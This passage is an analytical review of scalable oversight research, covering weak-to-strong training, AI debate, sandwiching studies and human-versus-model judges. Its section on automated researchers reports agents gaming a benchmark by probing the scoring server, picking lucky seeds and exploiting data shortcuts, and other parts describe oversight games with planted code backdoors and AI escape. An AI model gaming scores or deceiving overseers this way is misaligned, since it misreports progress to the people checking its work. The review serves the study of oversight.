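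Burns and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary. Debate could produce better labels, and a student could then improve on them. But the combined benefit might be smaller than the sum of the separate benefits. If the errors that survive a debate follow a pattern, such as a preference for confident claims, a student could learn them more easily than the scattered mistakes of a judge working alone.

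## Checking results on new data, larger models and wider gaps

A method can succeed in a toy problem because of some quirk of the dataset or the models. Rerunning the method with a different dataset or model tests for this. In the rebuilt pixel game, for instance, consultancy looked nearly harmless on one of the six image datasets and poor on others.

This check matters more now that AI agents do some of the research. An agent that tries hundreds of methods against one score will find some that raise it, whether or not they work elsewhere.

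### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported giving the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. This resembles the reward modelling task, on which Burns and colleagues had recovered the smallest share of the performance gap.

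Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then had five days. Each worked in its own sandbox, designed its own experiments, and shared findings and code with the others. They never saw the correct test answers; they sent their predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. After 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, the agents' best method reached 0.97.

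The comparison with the human researchers is uneven, because the agents had far more working time and could invent methods instead of tuning old ones. The agents also needed some direction, since those that were not given different starting points soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

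Several of the best methods rely heavily on what the student has already learned. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's internal activity for a direction that separates the better reply from the worse one. This search needs no labels, but it doesn't identify which end of the direction means "better", so the method decides that by a majority of the teacher's labels. The student then trains on the teacher's labels, mostly those that agree with the direction. Finally, the method adjusts the student to give confident verdicts that stay the same when the two replies swap places.

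### Moving the methods to other tasks and a larger model

Wen and colleagues next applied two of the agents' methods to judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems. They could tune settings but not change the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which Anthropic describes as double the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the answers the student gave before any training, which were much less accurate on code.

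The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This method corrects the teacher's labels in four steps:

1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders.
2. Estimate how often the teacher is right on examples of each kind.
3. Combine the two opinions with Bayes' rule to get a new label.
4. Train the student on the new labels, then repeat the process with the trained student's opinions.

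Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, while the teacher prefers B and is right 60% of the time on such examples. The new probability for A is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

so the method overrules the teacher. If the student had given A only a 52% chance, the result would be 0.42 and the teacher's label would stand.

Something like the second case seems to have happened with Sonnet 4. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on new data, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues explain that the model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they failed to draw out the model's knowledge because they asked only for a one-letter answer, A or B.

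They have not yet tried letting the model reason before it answers, or scoring the probabilities it assigns to longer continuations. If either change produced stronger preferences and better labels, that would support their explanation. Comparing the corrected labels with the ground truth before training would also help show whether the correction or the training had failed.

Anthropic's announcement calls the method tried on Sonnet 4 the agents' most effective, but the technical report gives that method's PGR on the chat task as 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested at that scale.

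### How the agents gamed the benchmark

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- **Shortcuts in the data.** One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct. It ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On code, agents worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right.
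- **Lucky seeds.** An agent would train the same method with many random seeds, keep the model with the best test score, and use it to train the next one.
- **Answers from the scoring server.** An agent could change its prediction on a single question and see whether the PGR rose. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.
- **Running the programs.** Instead of predicting whether a program was correct, agents wrote tests and ran it.

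Anthropic says the researchers caught and disqualified these entries. But none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix.

Seed selection is probably the hardest to rule out, because people do it too, sometimes without meaning to. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, and the floor and ceiling are 20 points apart. The PGR then has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the best of 20 runs of an unchanged method will score about 0.09 above the average run.

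Two defences against shortcuts did little. Limiting the number of submissions worked only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of research. Under any practical limit, agents used the same tricks but chose their submissions more carefully. Harder test questions did not expose the shortcuts either. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on separate test sets meant to differ from the training data.

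Wen and colleagues used the chat task for the main search because it was the hardest to game. But the agents could score themselves on its test set as often as they liked, so it worked more like a development set than a held-out test. The results on mathematics and code are therefore better evidence for the best method than its 0.97 on chat.

### Safeguards

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by the Anthropic-affiliated researchers Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested stronger protections on a different problem. Agents had to train small models out of ten bad habits, including deception and flattery. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. Another model read their code before training began, and the researchers checked the results on an extra benchmark that the agents didn't know about.

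For each habit, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those involved rerunning the same model to get a higher score by chance.

The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. To see whether this mattered, Chen and colleagues let one team optimise for a single benchmark of prompt injection, where a model must ignore instructions hidden in the material it processes. The winning method closed 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so on the last it did slightly worse than no training. An ordinary average of the three would still look respectable at 20%. The study's main runs used the geometric mean, which counts as zero if any benchmark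 fails to improve.

Agents can also search for a method directly on the large model, which avoids transferring one from a small model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But the same audit guided the search, so the result still needs to be checked on a new test.

For weak-to-strong experiments, these studies suggest several precautions:

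1. **Keep whole datasets out of the search.** A new split of the same data may contain the same shortcuts. Once researchers use a dataset to choose between methods, they need another for the final test.
2. **Limit scoring and record every attempt.** The final figure should be an average over fresh seeds, not the best run.
3. **Inspect the winning method.** A high score can't reveal that a program simply ran the code it was supposed to judge.
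4. **Check that the weak labels were needed.** Run the method again with the teacher's labels shuffled at random. If the PGR hardly changes, the teacher contributed nothing.

The last check would immediately expose the most-common-answer trick. It could also fail a legitimate method that relies entirely on the student's own knowledge. Such a method might be valuable, but its success would not be evidence that weak supervision works.

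### Deciding which labels to trust

The datasets in Wen and colleagues' transfer tests each came with training data for the teacher. A harder test gives the teacher unfamiliar data to label. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* had AlexNet, trained on ordinary photographs, label images corrupted in 19 ways. The student did worse than AlexNet for 11 of the 19.

These are the results for plain training on three other image tasks, where the new data came from different places or times, and for ordinary ImageNet photographs:

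| Images | Data | Teacher | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | New locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue samples | New hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images | New dates | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet | Familiar | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |

The student recovered about 60% of the gap on familiar photographs and almost none on the other three tasks.

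The researchers' remedy, RAVEN, uses several AlexNets trained from different random seeds as teachers. The student first learns from images on which all the teachers agree, then adjusts how much weight to give each teacher as training continues. With three teachers, the average PGR on the unfamiliar tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.16. In most cases the student gave the most weight to the best teacher, without seeing any correct answers.

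The text experiments are harder to interpret. Some teachers were trained to recognise helpful replies but then labelled replies for harmlessness. With plain training, their students recovered 0.22 of the gap, compared with 0.23 for students whose teachers were trained on harmlessness. But the students with mismatched teachers had three times as much training data, which may have hidden how much the mismatch reduced performance.

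Another approach is to judge individual labels instead of teachers. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, give each weak label a trust score and use the scores to filter the training data. In tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained on the filtered labels matched students trained on the ground truth, and sometimes beat them. They could do better because some of the ground-truth labels were not the best ones. A PGR above 1 can therefore be valid, but it is a good reason to check the ground-truth labels.

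The gains also grew when each student became the teacher of the next. This is encouraging for plans to supervise very strong systems through a chain of intermediate ones. Burns and colleagues had found such chains useful mainly in chess.

### Measuring the gap in Elo points

Comparing a few pairs of models reveals little about how the gap between teacher and student affects results, because an experimenter can't change the gap without changing the teacher or the student, and each has effects of its own. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that a student with 7 billion parameters improved more with a 7-billion-parameter teacher than with a 1.5-billion one, which seems to favour small gaps. It also found that going from a 3-billion teacher to a 7-billion student gave larger gains than going from 1.5 billion to 3 billion, even though that gap is wider.

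Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to map the effect of the gap by playing up to 14 models against each other in every pairing. They measured skill in *Elo points*, a rating system from chess in which only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated E₁ beats one rated E₂ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Equal players each win half the time. A player 100 points behind wins 36% of the time, one 200 points behind wins 24%, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

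Each model has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. In each game it also has one rating as the *Guard*, which plays the supervisor, and another as *Houdini*, which tries to defeat the Guard. Engels and colleagues fitted lines showing how the game ratings change with the general rating.

| Game | What the Guard must do | Effect of a higher general rating | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
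|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As villagers, identify a secret killer among the players | Both roles improve, Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two debaters | Only Guard improves | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | Both roles improve, Houdini faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Only Guard improves | 9.4% |

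*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* correctly notes that debate had the highest success rate of the four games, but debate is also the easiest to win by chance. A judge who tosses a coin would be right 50% of the time, while random players almost never win the other three games. The debate judge did less than two percentage points better than guessing.

### Crossing a wide gap in steps

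The success rates in the table assume that the supervisor can use intermediate models. It first oversees a slightly stronger model. If that works, that model then supervises a third, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose game ratings rise point for point with general ratings, and a Guard's game rating is 400 points above that of a Houdini with equal general ability. The Guard has no lead over a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points higher, so it wins half the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, the chance of success is 76% at each step and 58% for both. The chance of completing three equal steps is 56%, so two steps are best.

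If the Guard has no such lead, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only about 6% of the time, and using an intermediate model lowers the chance of success. Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight game should favour the supervisor from the start, and that extra ability should help the supervisor more than the system it oversees.

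### How far the curves can stretch

The 400-point figures are extrapolations, because the models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points. The estimates also assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. Ratings did level off in a simple counting game that Engels and colleagues used to test their approach, because a model that has found the winning strategy can't improve on it.

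In Backdoor Code, models with higher general ratings did better as Houdini because they more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect. Once nearly every attempt works, this improvement will stop and the line for this game could flatten. If stronger models also learn to hide their backdoors, it could become steeper. We can't tell from the 2025 data which will happen.

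The chain calculation also assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the next. A model that slipped past its supervisor might be a poor supervisor itself, or might help the next model escape. The Houdinis were ordinary models instructed to deceive, and Engels and colleagues suggest that models trained to be adversarial would make a more realistic test.

Researchers could now test the curves on much stronger models. They could fit them to the 2025 models, predict how often each old Guard should beat each new Houdini, and then play the games.

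## Checking the weak model against human judges

To learn whether the weak supervisor makes the same mistakes as a person, researchers also have to use human judges, because testing a method on larger models and new datasets doesn't show this. If a trick fools a small model but no human, a defence against it does nothing for human oversight, and a method that fails because of it might still work with people.

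### Sandwiching

In a *sandwiching* experiment, the strong system is better at a task than one group of people and worse than another. For example, a language model might have absorbed more medical research than any clinician, along with a lot of outdated and false advice. People without medical training try to get reliable advice from it without consulting doctors or medical books, and doctors then assess how well they did. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, but here the doctors can check their work.

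In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version of this design, which they took from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. Five people answered exam questions on many subjects, and five others answered questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. Each person answered 100 questions with help from a chat assistant and then a different 100 alone.

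| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The PGR is 0.55 for the exam questions and 0.63 for reading, with unaided people as the floor and experts as the ceiling. These figures exclude one participant per task who scored far higher than the others without help (84% and 89%). These participants already had the skills the assistant was supposed to supply, but excluding them also makes it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help.

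The assistant also made people more confident, and sometimes overconfident. On 84 exam questions, the participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% but was right on only 81% of them.

Participants developed their own tactics for questioning the assistant. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic, and they asked about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation each time so that one reply would not influence the next. A model in their place would have to find such tactics itself or get them from its instructions.

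### A weaker model in the non-experts' place

*Artificial sandwiching* replaces the non-experts with a weaker language model. Experiments with models take hours rather than weeks, so researchers can try many protocols this way and test only the most promising ones with people.

The weak model has to be unable to solve the task alone but capable enough to make a real attempt at supervising. The two models also have to be in some conflict. If they are a small and a large version of the same helpful assistant, the small one does best by asking for the answer and accepting it, which does not test oversight. Debate and consultancy create a conflict by having a model argue for a wrong answer.

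Even then, the experiment gives researchers no practice with real people who misread instructions or lose patience. Nor do they have to find out what a person wants, because the answer key already defines success.

### Early experiments with people

The 2018 debate paper included a game for people as well as the MNIST experiment. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that is hidden from the judge. The players argue in ordinary language and can draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each player may reveal one pixel per game.

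Suppose Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to claim the animal is a dog, says the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. If a player could expose a lie by revealing a pixel but chooses not to, they in effect admit that their opponent is right, so one pixel each is enough.

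Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie successfully against an opponent who knew how to play. They reported no win rates and left formal experiments for later.

They were less sure about questions the judge already has an opinion on. People tend to rate an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, a habit psychologists call *belief bias*. A debate follows only one line of argument, so it may never reach the premise the judge is wrong about. Possible remedies included using several judges, selecting better ones and changing their instructions. Irving and Amanda Askell argued in 2019 that AI safety needs social scientists, because only experiments with people can answer questions like these.

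The first controlled studies, two from 2022 by Parrish and colleagues, found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about long stories. Carro and colleagues attribute this to the shortness of the debates and the participants' incomplete access to the information.

Michael and colleagues got a positive result in 2023 with longer debates about the same kind of story. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The judge could not read the story but could question both sides and decide when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, there was no difference between debate and consultancy.

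The comparison was not perfectly controlled, since the team began the debates in February and devised consultancy only in June, when participants had more practice. The extra practice would probably have favoured consultancy, if anything.

In a third of the mistaken debate verdicts, the human judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing sides, before the debaters could respond. This error wouldn't appear in experiments where a model judge always reads a transcript of fixed length, because that judge can't stop early.

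### People and models judging the same stories

In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and compared human judges with model judges. They recruited 30 people and, after training, kept 21 whose verdicts agreed with those of other judges and whose explanations were good. The final test covered 47 questions and produced 953 human judgements.

| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
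| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both human and model judges. Consultancy raised it by 18 points for humans but only 6 for models. An experimenter with only model judges would have ranked the three conditions correctly but overestimated debate's advantage over consultancy, which was 22 points with models and 10 with humans.

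Khan and colleagues also showed GPT-4-Turbo the transcripts that people had judged. It was consistently overconfident, and was sometimes more than 98% confident in a verdict that it reversed when the two answers swapped places. People judging debates were underconfident. An experimenter who kept only the human verdicts with at least 75% confidence would retain 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts would be right.

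The model judges also preferred longer arguments and tended to believe quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. Letting judges question the debaters did not change human judges' accuracy but lowered the models'.

Making a model judge more accurate may not make it more like a person. GPT-3.5-Turbo improved when Khan and colleagues trained it on the correct verdicts for debates from the 2023 study, but got worse when they trained it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning.

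### Ten technologies and 507 people

Carro and colleagues' study from October 2026 is the most direct test so far of substituting a weak model for a human judge. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, exascale computers and images of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. In every pair, one statement is true and the other fits the false belief that the development never happened. For example, in a pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

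Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per speech. The judges weren't experts, but no information was hidden from them. Each participant first said whether the development had happened, then chose between the two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with the false general belief.

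The study analyses 507 human decisions, although the group sizes in its appendix add up to 493:

| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
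| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

The p-values are corrected for the number of tests. The p-value in the third row compares the final score with guessing, because the questions before and after were different.

The main result is the 16-point rise in the second row. That group started well below 50%, so some of the rise may be regression to the mean. The last two groups also read a debate and answered again before talking to anyone. Across all three groups, which had 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching from the wrong statement to the right one and 25 switching the other way. The combined result is stronger evidence that debate helped, but it suggests a gain of about 10 points instead of 16.

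In consultancy, 16 people switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Their average confidence still rose from 57% to 73%, more than in the debate group.

The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than the evidence that it helps. The final scores of the 324 debate readers and the 80 people in consultancy differ by about 10 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −2 to 22. A larger study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), compared 448 debates with 448 consultancies about COVID-19. Debate led to more accurate judgements from both people with mainstream views and sceptics.

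### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 decisions from model judges. These are the results for models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
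| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 fell slightly more after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

The paper's title says that people correct their judgements through debate and weaker models do not. But the models already knew most of the answers and had less to gain, so this difference does not show that weak models are poor substitutes for human judges. GPT-5.2's errors fell by more than a third, while those of the 324 people fell by about a fifth. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This would explain why Khan and colleagues' model judges, which could not have known the stories,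 gained as much as people did.

The small models favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. This bias explains much of their apparent failure to learn from debate. Carro and colleagues found no such bias in Claude Sonnet 4 when they tested it with instructed beliefs.

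### Giving models a false belief

To lower the models' starting accuracy, Carro and colleagues told each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief about the topic. The human figures here combine the three debate groups:

| Judge | All judges, before → after | Judges with the false belief, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48.5% → 58.6% | 28.0% → 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% → 60.1% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
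| GPT-4o | 53.8% → 60.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% → 53.8% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5% → 52.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3% → 50.8% | 13.1% → 8.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro started at about the same accuracy as people and improved by about as much. GPT-4o improved somewhat less, and the other three models hardly changed overall. GPT-5.2 was the only model to improve significantly without an instructed belief, but with one, it moved further towards the false belief.

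These instructions are a crude way to imitate a mistaken person. The judge was told to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a judge that doesn't change its answer may be following only the first instruction. The models also applied their assigned beliefs more rigidly than people applied real ones. Before the debate, models chose the statement that fitted their general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people.

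Each mixed group had one person and two model judges, one model with the true belief and the other with the false one. After the debate and before any discussion, average accuracy had risen by about 13 points for the models and 4 for the people.

The evidence is narrower than the number of model decisions suggests. The decisions all concern the same 100 pairs of statements on ten topics, and every false statement relies on the same kind of mistake. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them. More decisions about these pairs would reduce the noise for each model but wouldn't show whether the results hold for other subjects.

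The study therefore gives good reason to reject some stand-ins for human judges, such as a model that already knows the answer or one that sides with the first speaker, but it is weak evidence against model judges in general. The differences in confidence may be harder to fix. In the debate group, people became more confident as they became more accurate, while Claude Sonnet 4's confidence fell in every condition, even where its accuracy rose. A method that relies on the judge's stated confidence may transfer to people less well than one that relies only on the judge's verdicts.

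### Juries

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which is a problem when they replace several people. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%. The accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to hold certain beliefs, rose from 50.5% to 53.8%, which could be chance.

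Discussion made no real difference to people's accuracy. When three copies of Claude had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, and the judge in the minority was about ten times as likely to switch sides as one in the majority. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved with discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different personas, so either difference could explain the improvement.

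### Calibrating a model judge

Irving and colleagues proposed a simple check for a model that predicts human verdicts, which is to show the same debates to the model and to people. The experiments above suggest how to turn this into a full calibration:

1. Decide which people the model is supposed to represent. University debaters, trained annotators and online volunteers have all served as "the human judge", and they differ a good deal.
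2. Test both on the questions before any debate. If the model already knows the answers, hide a source text from it or choose other questions. Telling it to believe something false is a last resort.
3. Give both the same transcripts, with half in each order, and record verdicts and confidence before and after.
4. Compare the gain from each protocol as well as the accuracy. Khan and colleagues' model judges would have passed a test of whether debate beats consultancy and failed a test of by how much.
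5. Check whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose a person and a model each misjudge 40 of 200 debates. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 8. If they are both wrong on 30, the model shares most of the person's mistakes. Two people should judge the same debates as well, because a model can't be expected to match a person more closely than another person does.
6. Recruit enough people. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% accuracy in two separate groups takes about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of success. Testing each person before and after usually takes fewer.

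The human sample can also correct the model's results. Suppose a model judge is right on 76% of 2,000 debates. On a random 200 of them, people are right 84% of the time and the model 75%. Adding the nine-point difference to 76% gives an estimate of 85% for people on the full set. The size of the smaller sample limits the correction's precision, and the correction applies only to debates of the same kind.

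Training changes how the models debate, so people need to judge new transcripts from several stages of training. Human judges would probably ignore the fake remarks of approval that fooled the judge in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, but a fluent wrong proof might fool them too.

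## Whether the results carry over to superintelligent systems

Researchers can check a model judge against real people. They can't do the same for the strong system, because nobody has yet built a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at nearly everything. To get from a toy problem to such a system, they need an argument. Five are in use, though some are only implicit in how researchers describe their results:

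| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gap | Oversight gets harder as the system pulls ahead of its supervisor, whatever their absolute abilities. A small model and a large one can reproduce that gap. | A method that lets a small model supervise a large one will let people supervise a superintelligence. |
| Mechanism | Theory explains why an opponent makes lying a losing strategy. Experiments show an opponent having this effect. Stronger players come closer to the perfect play that the theory assumes. | Debate will keep working as systems improve. |
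| Trend | Success rates change smoothly with ability. The trend continues beyond the models tested. | Researchers can estimate how often oversight will fail across a wide gap. |
| Succession | Each generation of models is only a little more capable than the last. Oversight works across small gaps. | People never have to supervise a superintelligence directly. |
| Elimination | The toy problem is easier than the real one. A method that fails at an easier problem will fail at a harder one. | Researchers can drop methods that fail in toy problems. |

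### Is the gap all that matters?

Burns and colleagues make the relative-gap argument most openly, treating a small model supervising a large one and people supervising superhuman models as two cases of the same problem. Kenton and colleagues apply the idea to debate training, where the judge is weaker than the model it rewards and represents a person who can't accurately evaluate a slightly superhuman AI.

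Wang's experiments count against the premise that only the gap between judge and model matters. In three of them, the same 0.5B model trained against judges from different model families, each with seven or eight billion parameters, so the gap in size was about the same. After 100 training steps, one judge was accepting 37% of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected, another 67% and the third 85%. Across all 12 pairings, this share was more closely related to how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start (a rank correlation of −0.69) than to the gap in skill between judge and model (−0.30). Twelve pairings are too few to be sure that the two correlations really differ. But if judges of similar size can differ this much, the size of the gap alone isn't enough to predict how a human judge would do.

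A defender of the argument can reply that both the gap and the supervisor's errors have to match those in the real problem. Burns and colleagues largely accept this. They think their setup removes one of the main differences between earlier experiments and the real problem, and they name two that remain.

### Imitation saliency and pretraining leakage

*Imitation saliency* is how easily the strong model can copy its supervisor. A student can fit a set of labels either by working out the right answers or by predicting which labels its supervisor would give. Language models learn from human writing, so future ones will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes. The students in the 2023 experiments had no comparable training in predicting a small classifier. A superhuman model might therefore learn to repeat a common human misconception even though it could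 give the correct answer, while a student in the toy problem would have had trouble learning its supervisor's errors.

Imitation could also undermine the confidence loss, which strengthens whatever answer the student already leans towards. If the student leans towards what a person would say rather than the truth, the loss will strengthen that answer.

*Pretraining leakage* concerns where the strong model got its knowledge. GPT-4's pretraining data very probably included simple science questions like those in the tests, with human-written answers. If so, the weak labels only had to bring out something the model had already read. Nobody has written down the superhuman answers, so a superhuman model would have to discover them some other way, such as by trial and error, and they might be harder to bring out. There is some evidence that the knowledge in the toy problem was easy to bring out,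 since for the largest models, showing five examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

Burns and colleagues think both differences could make their results look better than they should. They suggest several ways to reduce them:

- **Use human supervisors who know less.** Children in third grade, aged eight or nine, could supervise the strongest current models. If the results resembled those with small models as supervisors, imitation saliency would be less of a worry.
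- **Use students that have never seen the answers.** The AlexNet experiment is a first attempt.
- **Control where the training text comes from.** In the reward modelling task, some of the replies came from people or stronger models. Future experiments could collect them only from weaker models.
- **Make the tasks more realistic.** Students could produce long answers instead of choosing between two, and researchers could check whether a reward model trained on weak labels survives an assistant that optimises against it.

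None of these experiments removes both problems. A model supervised by children has still been trained on what adults wrote about the same questions, so leakage remains. The models that AlexNet supervised had seen no class labels beforehand, but AlexNet doesn't make human mistakes. An experiment that avoided both problems would need human supervisors and a subject that people have hardly written about, and an answer key for such a subject would be hard to find.

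Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which is encouraging. But none of those students had learned to predict its supervisor beforehand, so the trend might reverse when the supervisor is a person.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Irving and colleagues use the mechanism argument when they say that an agent trained to play optimally would become honest if the honest player beats every liar in an experiment. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than other remedies to keep working as models improve, because the critic improves along with the model it criticises.

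The main theoretical objection is the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find in a practical amount of time, even if both know there is one. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and finding the wrong step would take years of computing. Under the usual rules, her opponent Bob has to point to a bad step. He can only guess, so 999 times out of 1,000 the judge will check a sound step and rule for Alice. Such arguments arose unprompted in debates between people, in experiments published in 2020.

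The pixel games can't produce an obfuscated argument. In the 2026 rebuild, the players can examine every possible set of revealed cells, so an opponent always finds the best reply. An honest player's win in such a game is therefore no evidence that honest debaters could find the flaw in a long argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to solve this problem by changing what Bob has to do:

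1. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that subclaim in the same way until the question is simple enough for a person to judge.

Bob can now cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the flaw. In the example, he can give each of the 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9%. If he treats them as independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't name a step where 99.9% is clearly a bad estimate, and hiding the flaw from both players now puts her at a disadvantage.

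Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can beat any dishonest estimator. The argument has to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't change the conclusion. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using about as much computation as the prover.

This condition excludes some good arguments. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can give each step the same 99.9% as before, and the probability that the whole argument holds again falls to 37%. Alice can truthfully object that a figure is too low, but correcting an error of 0.1 percentage points gains her very little. An argument from 1,000 tests of a program avoids this problem if any 900 of them would be convincing. The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they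 are true or false, because it can't distinguish the two. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as a loss of usefulness rather than safety.

The proof's history is a reason for some caution about theoretical arguments. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the probability of one subclaim given others. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found the error and replaced the definition with one that uses each subclaim's own probability. Even a correct theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce the honest strategies. Guan and Hou's small models learned to exploit the estimator instead.

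### A judge who makes the same mistake every time

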